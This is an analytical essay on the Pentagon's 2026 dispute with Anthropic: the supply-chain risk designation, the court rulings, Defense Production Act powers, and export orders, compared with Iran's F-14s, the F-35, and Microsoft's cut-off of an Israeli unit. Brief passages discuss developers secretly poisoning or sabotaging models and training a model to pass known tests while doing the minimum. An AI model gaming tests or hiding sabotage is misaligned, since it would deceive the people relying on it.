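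The threat of exclusion is weaker if the developer thinks a court might overturn it. In the earlier example, exclusion raised the developer's loss from refusing from 5 to 20, so instead of being paid 4 for the new version, it had to give up something worth 3.5. If the developer sees a 50% chance that a court will overturn the exclusion, its expected loss is 12.5, and it is paid 0.25 for the new version and gives up nothing else.

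Exclusion also burdens the government more than cancellation does, because its contractors have to replace the model too. Exclusion may also make other suppliers wary. Four technology trade associations filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the appeals court, and so did former service secretaries and a group of OpenAI and Google employees acting in a personal capacity. However, seven companies signed agreements with the Pentagon in May, two months after the designation, so any wariness did not leave the Pentagon short of suppliers.

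### Essential, dangerous or both?

When Hegseth met Dario Amodei on February 24, he threatened two opposite measures if Anthropic kept its limits: the supply-chain risk designation and an order under the Defense Production Act, which would have treated the company as essential to national security. Lin thought the second threat undermined the first, because a company essential to national security does not endanger it.

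A supplier can be both essential to a government and a risk to it. An army that buys all its shells from one factory, for example, is in danger because it depends on that factory. But compulsion keeps the supplier's product in use while exclusion removes it, so a government that expected sabotage would have little reason to force the supplier to deliver more.

The Pentagon's conduct suggests it was more worried about refusal than sabotage. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" at the meeting and did not call it insecure. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the formal determination, his negotiator, Emil Michael, sent Amodei new contract language and wrote "I think we are very close here". New language could resolve a dispute with a company that openly refuses certain uses, but it would not protect the Pentagon from one that would secretly poison its models. Hegseth had also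 offered to spare Anthropic the designation if it accepted his term, so he was using the designation as a penalty for refusing.

Trump's post on the day of the ban contained a similar contradiction. He wrote that the government did not need or want Anthropic's technology, but also threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company didn't help with the phase-out. He named no law that would let him impose them. Anthropic pointed out to the appeals court that the Pentagon was requiring the company to keep supplying Claude while barring contractors from using it.

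The demand makes more sense as bargaining. The government threatened Anthropic at the start of the phase-out, when no rival model was ready to take over most of Claude's classified work and losing the company's help would have hurt the government more than it would six months later. Anthropic offered that help at nominal cost, so nobody found out what would have happened if it had refused.

### Two statutes and two rulings

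The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. The first, Section 3252 of the military code, lets the secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems because of the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert them. The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, refers to "any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Challenges under the 2018 act go directly to the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

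On August 27 Lin ruled that Anthropic did not meet the first law's definition and that the government had punished it for its public criticism, which violated the First Amendment. She relied partly on Michael's memorandum, which cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason its risk level had risen. She also found that Section 3252 gave Hegseth no power to stop other agencies from using Claude or contractors from dealing with Anthropic on unrelated work.

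The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation on September 25 by two votes to one. Katsas, writing for the majority, found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. He based this on the timing, in an extract published in Reason as *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). The Pentagon gave Anthropic a contract in 2025, although the company had argued for limits on AI since its founding. The Pentagon kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay on AI weapons in January 2026, and acted only when he turned down its final demand.

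The timing is good evidence that the refusal started the process, but weaker evidence of why the government chose such a broad punishment. Michael's memorandum suggests that the publicity played some part in that choice. The distinction matters to a developer because Lin's ruling gives a company some protection against retaliation for explaining its refusal in public, while the D.C. Circuit's ruling leaves the company free to speak but allows the Pentagon to exclude it for the refusal itself.

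The two rulings leave the Pentagon with its most useful power, which is to keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work on them. Lin ruled against the wider measures, which could have cost Anthropic far more, though Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

Delay also helps the government, because a developer can lose the government's business even if it later wins in court. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the designation during the case. It weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against judicial management of military AI in wartime. Contractors therefore still could not use Anthropic's models on defence contracts, MeriTalk reported. In September the majority accepted that the Pentagon could exclude the company first and hear its objections later. Lin's final ruling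 came five days before the Pentagon's deadline for removing Claude, by which time rivals' models had taken over most of the work.

### Is the ability to withhold a risk in itself?

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, filed the only outside brief on the Pentagon's side in the appeals court. After Lin's ruling, Thayer argued that she had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of a critical model reserves control over lawful military uses. On this view, the supplier's motives don't matter, because a unit that loses a model it relies on is just as badly off whether the company acted from conscience or malice.

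The D.C. Circuit's majority read the 2018 act similarly. It took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arrange, operate or control, and "deny" to mean decline to grant, so the law covered restrictions that Anthropic imposed openly and for reasons it considered good. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the test was what the company does, "not *why*" it does it.

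Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of the neighboring words in the statute, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and concluded that it covered only "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". In her view, the law did not apply to a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits that the government disliked. She wrote that, on the majority's reading, a contractor willing and able to enforce such limits poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation.

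Bot Mutiny also quotes her as saying that, under the ruling, Anthropic's presumed replacement would have to agree to the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat". That risk changes the earlier game between two developers. There, a company that lost 5 by accepting the Pentagon's term did better to refuse, whatever its rival did. Suppose that a developer that refuses alone is now also designated a threat, which lowers its payoff by 3. If its rival accepts, it gets −3 by refusing and −1 by accepting. It will therefore refuse only if it thinks its rival is more than 40 per cent likely to refuse too.

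CCIA, one of the trade associations that backed Anthropic, objects that the ruling treats open licence terms like hostile acts. Frazier argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, while Congress's words point to a different kind of threat. Anthropic claims in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

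Thayer is right that a customer should plan for a supplier's refusal, even a well-meant one. But his argument applies to any sole supplier, including an engine maker that declines to renew a contract. The usual remedy is a second supplier or a better contract. The 2018 act allows exclusion only if less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. The majority was satisfied that Hegseth had preferred a "clean break" to the delay and expense of examining every contractor's use of Claude. In the other case, Lin found nothing in the government's record about what milder measures it had considered.

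Trump had by then ordered one such measure. NSPM-11 bars companies from disabling, degrading or modifying an AI system that soldiers depend on without the government's approval, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*. The rule would barely constrain Anthropic's handling of copies on a closed network, which it cannot reach. It would matter more to a developer that serves the military over the internet, because developers regularly retire old versions and would now need approval to do so. But declining to supply the next model probably would not break the rule, since the existing one would keep working as well as before.

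Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on October 13 to reconsider the case, preferably with all its active judges. Former defense secretary Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. The request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026) predicted on November 20, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until the court decides, other developers negotiating with the Pentagon have to assume that refusing could get them excluded.

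### What the Defense Production Act can compel

The Defense Production Act of 1950 allows the US president to make a company accept defence orders and fill them before its other work. Wilfully disobeying is a crime, with a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison. A large AI developer could easily pay the fine, but its executives would take the prison term seriously.

In February the Pentagon already had copies of Claude, so an order under the act would mainly have served to get permission to use them without Anthropic's two limits. Whether the act can do this is unsettled. The Commerce Department's rules let a supplier reject such an order if the buyer won't meet the supplier's regularly established terms of sale. Anthropic could argue that its limits are regular terms, since its policy for the Pentagon had always contained them. The government could answer that Anthropic's terms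 were negotiable, since it had loosened many of the others for the military, and that limits on use aren't terms of sale.

An order to train a new version would be harder to defend. The same rules let a supplier refuse an order for something it doesn't supply, and Anthropic has never sold a version of Claude trained to carry out lethal autonomous warfare. The government might reply that this would be just one more of the special versions the company already makes for it. It would have a better case if it ordered a model that Anthropic was about to sell to everyone, because it would only be asking to be served first, which is what the act was written for.

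Anthropic might also argue that an order to retrain Claude would violate the First Amendment by forcing the company to express values it rejects. Apple made a similar argument in 2016, after a judge ordered it to write software that would help the FBI unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. The FBI relied on a different law, the All Writs Act of 1789. Apple estimated that the job would take six to ten employees two to four weeks, and training a new Claude would take far more people much longer. The FBI found another way into the phone and dropped the case, so no higher court decided whether the government can make a company's engineers write new code for it.

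Suppose that the government in the earlier example could get a finished new version by court order. Without willing support from the developer, the version is worth 95 instead of 100, and the legal fight reduces its value to the government by another 4, to 91. That is still better than the 87 it would get from the rival, so the developer's leverage falls from 13 to 9. Now suppose that the developer hasn't trained the version yet, and that unwilling staff would produce one worth only 88. After the legal fight the government would have 84, so it would do better to go to the rival, and the developer's leverage would stay at 13.

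### Good work is hard to command

The US government has used the Defense Production Act to get products made to its own design. In the 1960s it ordered chemical companies to make the herbicide Agent Orange to a formula the military prescribed, and officials could test whether a barrel contained the right mixture. The government can't prescribe a formula for an AI model better than any that exists, because nobody knows in advance which experiments will work.

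A government could demand that a model reach a certain score on a set of tests. But a developer can train a model to do well on known tests without making it much better at the work those tests are meant to measure. A developer that wanted to do the minimum could also give up on a promising method after one failed run. A court would find it very hard to tell this from the bad luck that is common in research.

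The engineers who do the work can also leave. The Defense Production Act lets the government give its orders priority, but that power doesn't cover employment contracts, and the Constitution's ban on involuntary servitude would stop the government from forcing engineers to stay. California, where Anthropic is based, doesn't enforce clauses that forbid employees to join a competitor. During Apple's dispute with the FBI, some Apple engineers told the New York Times that they might resign rather than write the software the FBI wanted. An AI researcher who resigned for the same reason could easily find another job.

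Chips are easier to commandeer than researchers, since the act also lets the president allocate materials and facilities. A president could try to direct a cloud company's chips to a government laboratory, which would be a serious threat to a developer that trains on them. But the laboratory would still need people who knew how to use the chips.

Forcing a developer to deliver a new version of its model would also give the Pentagon more reason to fear hidden changes in it. A company working under threat has more reason to make such changes than one paid to help, and its staff have more reason to ignore them. The Pentagon would have to test the model more thoroughly before relying on it, which would use up some of the time gained by forcing delivery.

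Simple help is easier to compel because an official can check whether a company has handed over the serving software, explained a setting or answered questions about an existing model, and none of this requires the company to invent anything. Trump's demand for help during the phase-out was mostly for this kind of work. A government can therefore use threats to keep its frozen model running, but threats are much less likely to get it a better model.

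### The order that shut off two models

In June the government used its power over exports against Anthropic. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the government ordered the company to suspend two models and that Indian developers lost access to them overnight. The Commerce Department acted on June 12 and the models returned on July 1, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare. The two models were Anthropic's most advanced, and the company withdrew them from all customers, including those in the United States.

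One likely reason an export order cut off even Americans is that US export rules can treat giving certain technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. Online providers seldom know their users' nationalities, so the safest way to comply may be to shut the model off for everyone.

The order cited security and had nothing to do with the two contract clauses. Still, it showed that the government could stop a developer's sales within a day, while a lawsuit takes months. A developer that sells worldwide has far more to lose from such an order than from the end of one Pentagon contract. The order has drawbacks for the government too, because American companies lose the model along with foreign ones, and foreign customers learn that their supply depends on the US government.

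A government that holds a copy of the weights is better protected than the Indian developers were, because its model keeps running. But an export order can stop the government from getting the next version. The order can also cover technical advice, so the developer's engineers might need a licence before they could help repair a fault.

### Whose leverage is it abroad?

The US government may have more power than an American developer to keep new model versions from a foreign customer, because it can also stop the developer's American rivals from supplying that customer.

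In the earlier example, suppose the customer is a foreign ministry and both the developer and its best rival are American. If only the developer refuses, the ministry switches to the rival and loses 13, as before. If Washington blocks both, the ministry is left with its frozen model, worth 80. Suppose it has been paying the developer 6.5 for the new version, which leaves it with 93.5. It would then give up as much as 13.5 more to keep Washington from blocking the supply, perhaps by buying American aircraft or supporting a trade policy. Washington could therefore get about twice as much from the ministry as the developer does.

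The US government might also be able to overrule a developer that refuses an ally. The Defense Production Act counts military assistance to foreign nations as national defence, and the Pentagon has agreements that let some allies ask it to prioritise their orders. No government is known to have used this route for an AI model, and the doubts about compelling new work would apply here too. But a developer can't be sure it would be able to withhold a finished model from an allied army.

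A government can avoid this problem by buying from a company in its own country. Constantin notes that the French developer Mistral has been building models for defence. Constantin also argues that a dispute like Anthropic's could not take the same form in Europe, because the EU's AI Act doesn't cover systems used only for military purposes, and a laboratory that refused a military use would rely on its contract. But European states also have coercive powers. A 2023 French law, for example, widened the state's power to requisition goods and services and to have its defence orders filled first.

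A ministry that prefers an American model can ask the developer to promise it every new version for ten years. Anthropic or OpenAI could make that promise in good faith, but could not keep it if the Commerce Department forbade delivery. The ministry would also need a promise from the US government, which a later president could withdraw.

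## What happened when earlier suppliers withheld support from states?

No developer is publicly known to have refused new versions of a model to a government that holds its weights, so the best evidence comes from other products. Iran kept its American F-14 fighters after losing their supplier in 1979. The Pentagon still has support from the manufacturers of its F-35 fighters, but it cannot maintain the aircraft without them. In 2025, Microsoft cut off an Israeli intelligence unit from some of its cloud services, citing its terms of use.

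### Iran's F-14s

In 1974 Iran ordered 80 F-14s and their long-range Phoenix missiles for roughly $2 billion, according to Task & Purpose. It built an air base for them and trained pilots, radar officers and mechanics. By 1978 the manufacturer, Grumman, had delivered 79 F-14s, and the last one stayed in the United States for tests. Iran had received 284 of the 714 missiles. After the 1979 revolution, it stopped receiving parts and technical help.

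The US government, not Grumman, cut off support for Iran's F-14s. It froze Iranian assets and imposed an embargo, as The National Interest's *The F-14 Tomcat is the Backbone of the Iranian Air Force* recounts. Grumman had good commercial reasons to keep supplying Iran. Iran was its only foreign customer for the aircraft, and an Iranian bank had lent the company $75 million in 1974, when it was short of cash. The case therefore shows what a customer can do without its supplier, but is little evidence of whether a company would choose to withdraw support.

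Iraq invaded Iran in September 1980, and Iran's F-14s fought for eight years without American support. Iran claimed that they shot down at least 160 Iraqi aircraft, 55 of them confirmed, and that it lost 16 F-14s, seven of them in accidents (The Space Review). Even if the true number was much closer to 55, the embargo did not ground the fleet during the war.

Iranian mechanics kept some F-14s flying by taking parts from others. Iran also bought parts on the black market, often through front companies. In 2007 the US authorities arrested a Long Island man for exporting F-14 parts to Malaysia on their way to Tehran, according to The National Interest's *What Do Iran and Top Gun Have in Common?*. The Pentagon had decided to destroy its remaining spares when the US Navy retired its own F-14s, so that none would reach Iran.

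Local manufacture took longer. Iran learned to make some parts and adapted its existing Hawk anti-aircraft missiles for use on the F-14. In 2018, almost 40 years after the last American delivery, it announced production of the Fakour-90, a missile that closely resembles the Phoenix.

More than 40 years after the revolution, observers believed that Iran still had 40 to 43 F-14s, of which about 20 could perform all their missions. If Iran lost 16 of its original 79 in the war with Iraq, another 20 or so later disappeared through accidents or because mechanics had stripped them. The number of working aircraft fell from 79 to about 20 in about 40 years, halving every 20 years on average. Lack of parts wasn't the only cause, since any fighter that old would have had problems. The US Navy had full support for its F-14s but still retired them in 2006.

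Iran kept its F-14s so long partly because it couldn't replace them. It bought a small number of Soviet-designed aircraft in the 1990s, but American pressure persuaded former Soviet republics to abandon further sales, according to Jalopnik's *Iran Was The Last Country Flying The F-14 Tomcat, Here's Why*. The United States restricted Iran's access to other aircraft as well as to spare parts, which Grumman could not have done by itself.

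The United States got little in return when it tried to use Iran's need for weapons as leverage. In 1985 and 1986 the Reagan administration secretly sold Iran anti-tank missiles and parts for its Hawk missiles, hoping that Iran would get American hostages in Lebanon released. The kidnappers freed three hostages, but militants in Lebanon soon seized three more. Iran wanted the weapons badly enough to pay for them, but the United States had no reliable way to make Iran secure the hostages' release.

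### The F-35 and the data the Pentagon lacks

The Pentagon has never lost its F-35 suppliers. Lockheed Martin, which makes the aircraft, and Pratt & Whitney, which makes the engine, also manage much of the repair work and parts supply. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has examined this arrangement since 2014.

GAO's latest report, *F-35 Sustainment* (2026), found that American F-35s could fly at least one of their assigned missions 67 per cent of the time in the 2021 fiscal year, but only 44 per cent in 2025. The share of time in which they could perform all their missions fell from 38 to 25 per cent. That is about the same as the proportion of Iran's original F-14s that observers thought fully capable after four decades of embargo. The two figures measure different things, but the F-35's record shows that even a customer on good terms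 with its supplier can have great trouble keeping its aircraft ready to fly.

The Pentagon lacks technical data, such as drawings and repair instructions, that belong to its contractors. In 2014 GAO advised the Pentagon to work out which data it had rights to, which it needed and what they would cost. The Pentagon agreed but has still not finished. Officials said in 2023 that many projects to help military mechanics do more repairs had never started, often because the data cost too much or negotiations with the companies took too long. By 2025 mechanics were finding corrosion they could not repair without a contractor.

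The Pentagon also lacks repair capacity. GAO reported in 2023 that more than 10,000 components were waiting for repair that March because the military was behind schedule in setting up its own workshops. The programme office now says it spent too much of its early budget on buying aircraft and too little on the means to maintain them.

To fix these problems, the programme office wants $13.7 billion more than the services had planned to spend by 2031. More than half would go on spare parts and repair materials. The office aims to have the aircraft able to fly at least one mission 80 per cent of the time by 2030. But the plan leaves out the long-standing shortage of technical data, and money alone may not produce enough parts. In a study, Lockheed Martin identified 48 parts that suppliers could not make fast enough.

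The decline had causes besides the contractors' control of data. The services bought too few spares, and most of the $13.7 billion makes up for budgets they had set too low. Air Force officials attributed the 2025 fall partly to software delays, which left some new aircraft unable to carry out missions when they arrived. An agency waiting for a delayed model update is better off than an air force with such aircraft, because its old model still works.

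The contracts give clearer evidence of bargaining power. From 2020 to 2023 the Pentagon offered Lockheed Martin extra fees for improving readiness, but set the minimum targets well below what the services said they needed. Programme officials told GAO this was partly because the contractor has "a lot of leverage in negotiations". They also had to satisfy foreign partners with different needs and sign the contracts on time.

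Lockheed Martin received over $55 million in fees for full readiness, although the unadjusted readiness figures would have earned it only about $30 million. The adjustments followed the contract, which excused delays the military services had caused. These sums are small in a programme whose 2024 support contract alone was worth about $1.6 billion. The weak targets matter more, because they show that the Pentagon could not get the company to promise more, even without a threat to withhold support.

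The Pentagon's efforts to take over the work are moving slowly. It plans to transfer the supply of parts to funds run by the Air Force and the Navy, but not before October 2028. It first has to find out how many parts it has bought and where they are, because it has no complete record. By March 2026 it had carried out 14 of the 46 recommendations that GAO had made on the F-35 since 2014.

The US government has negotiated with the F-35's makers over data for more than a decade, but it gave Anthropic three days to accept its terms. It could replace Claude within seven months, but it owns over 800 F-35s, plans to buy about 1,700 more and has no similar aircraft to switch to.

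### Microsoft and the Israeli unit

In 2022, Unit 8200, which intercepts communications for the Israeli military, began storing Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud service. The unit had concluded that its own computers could not hold the calls of an entire population, according to *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025). Much of the data was in a Microsoft data centre in the Netherlands.

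Microsoft hosted the data but says it did not know what was in it. After press reports and employee complaints, it reviewed its work for the Israeli military by interviewing dozens of staff and reading internal documents. In May 2025 it announced that it had found no evidence of its cloud or AI services being used to target or harm people in Gaza (Microsoft, 2025). On August 6 the Guardian and two Israeli publications described the archive of calls, citing sources who knew about the project, and Microsoft hired a law firm to investigate.

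The investigators did not open the customer's files, because Microsoft had promised its customers privacy. They looked at the company's own financial records, documents and messages, which supported parts of the Guardian's account by showing that the Israeli defence ministry was using AI services and storage in the Netherlands. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, acknowledged that the Guardian's sources had information the company could not get for itself. Although Microsoft ran the computers involved and its contract forbade mass surveillance, it learned where to look from the newspaper, about three years after the storage began.

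On September 25, 2025, Microsoft announced that it had disabled some cloud storage and AI services that the unit used. It had other reasons to act besides its terms of use. Employees and investors were pressuring it, and IHRB's *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* reports that the company was alarmed at the legal risk of having the data in the European Union.

Within days of the August article, and before the decision, the unit appears to have moved the calls, as much as 8,000 terabytes of data, out of the Netherlands. Intelligence sources said it planned to put them on Amazon's cloud, according to *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, the Irish Examiner's reprint of a Guardian report. Amazon did not comment, so it is unclear whether it took the data or whether the surveillance continued there.

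Israeli officials told reporters that the unit had backed everything up and that the cut-off had done no operational damage. They had an obvious reason to play it down, and a later US prosecution suggests, if the report of it is accurate, that the unit saved most of what it needed but not everything. In October 2026 The Yeshiva World's *Evidence at Risk* reported on the case of a man accused of taking part in the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023. Israel's internal security service, the Shin Bet, had given the FBI six recordings of his calls. A Shin Bet representative wrote that Israel had been unable to reach the originals since September 2025 because Microsoft had blocked access. Copies still exist, and the court has not excluded them.

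Microsoft enforced its limit on only one unit and kept most of the customer's business. Its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* confirmed in June 2026 that the Israeli defence ministry still buys Microsoft's software, cloud storage and AI services, including translation. Anthropic, by contrast, lost all its work for most of the Pentagon over two clauses. One difference is that Microsoft was dealing with a foreign government, which had far less power to harm it than the US government had to harm Anthropic.

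### What carries over to weights

The table compares the position of each customer with that of a government that has a model's weights on its own computers.

| | Iran's F-14s | American F-35s | Azure services | A model's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the customer has if support stops | The aircraft and its spares | The aircraft and some spares | Only the data it has copied | The whole working model |
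| Does the product wear out? | Yes | Yes | The supplier maintains it | No, but the chips do |
| Can the customer copy it? | A few parts, with difficulty | Not without more technical data | No, only its own data | Yes, perfectly |
| Are there close substitutes? | Few | None | Yes | Yes, for most work |

An embargo hurts the owner of a fighter because every flight uses up parts. Each time Iran's mechanics stripped an aircraft for parts, they had one fewer to fly. A government can copy a model without losing the original, and every copy works as well as the original. Since Iran could keep a fixed stock of aircraft going for decades without Grumman's help, a government should find it easier to keep running a model that no longer receives updates, as long as it can get chips and maintain the serving software.

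Copying also makes an embargo on new versions harder to enforce. Iran's smugglers had to keep finding parts, and each shipment gave the American authorities another chance to catch them. A government cut off by a developer would need only one copy of the new weights, perhaps from an allied government or a disloyal employee. Over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection, the unit's 8,000 terabytes would take about a week to move, and a one-terabyte model would take 80 seconds. The developer might never find out, because the American satellites that could photograph F-14s at Iranian bases can't show which model a computer is running.

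For the same reason, a developer could not easily withhold support as narrowly as Microsoft did. Microsoft ran the computers, so it could disable one unit's subscriptions and leave the rest of the ministry alone. If a developer gave a new model to a ministry's hospitals but refused it to its spies, the ministry could give the spies a copy. The developer would have to rely on the contract to prevent this, or withhold the new version from the whole ministry.

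The history of aircraft probably understates a developer's leverage in one respect, because AI models become outdated faster than fighters. An F-14 delivered in 1978 could still beat most Iraqi aircraft several years later, so Iran lost little by missing the next American fighter. The best models overtake a frozen one within months, so refusing a government the next version could hurt it within a year, even though the old one still works.

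The effect of withholding support depends on whether the state can find a substitute. When Microsoft refused service to Israel's Unit 8200, the unit expected to find another cloud company within weeks, and the Pentagon found other AI developers. Iran and the F-35's owners had no similar alternative. A single developer's refusal therefore looks more like Microsoft's than like the embargo on Iran. The embargo is a better guide to what a foreign ministry would face if Washington stopped every American developer from supplying it and also put pressure on suppliers elsewhere. Even then, the ministry could download open-weight models that are already public, whereas Iran had no comparable replacement for its fighter aircraft.

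The F-35 shows how costly it is to leave support rights until later. A government buying a model should ask for the serving software's source code, permission to fine-tune the weights and the developer's test results before it signs, while other developers are still competing for the contract. With complete drawings, the Pentagon could repair an F-35 or have another company make its parts, but it could not work out from them how to design the next fighter. The equivalent documents for a model would help a government run and adapt it, but its engineers could not learn from them how to train a much better one.

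Lockheed Martin has leverage over the Pentagon because thousands of parts, workshops and procedures fit only its aircraft. The closest equivalent in AI is a platform such as Maven, which can be harder to replace than the model it runs. If an AI supplier ever gains as much leverage over the Pentagon as the F-35's makers have, it may be the contractor that runs the platform.

The Microsoft case is the best example of how a company learns that a customer has broken its terms. Microsoft could check the newspaper's story against its own records of storage and AI use. A developer whose model weights are on a government's own machine has no such records, so it might have only a leak to rely on.

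Cutting off support may also reduce suppliers' power later. Berger warns that if companies often end services to security agencies, the agencies may avoid private suppliers, especially foreign ones. An agency that still wanted a private developer's model could protect itself by insisting on its own copy of the weights.
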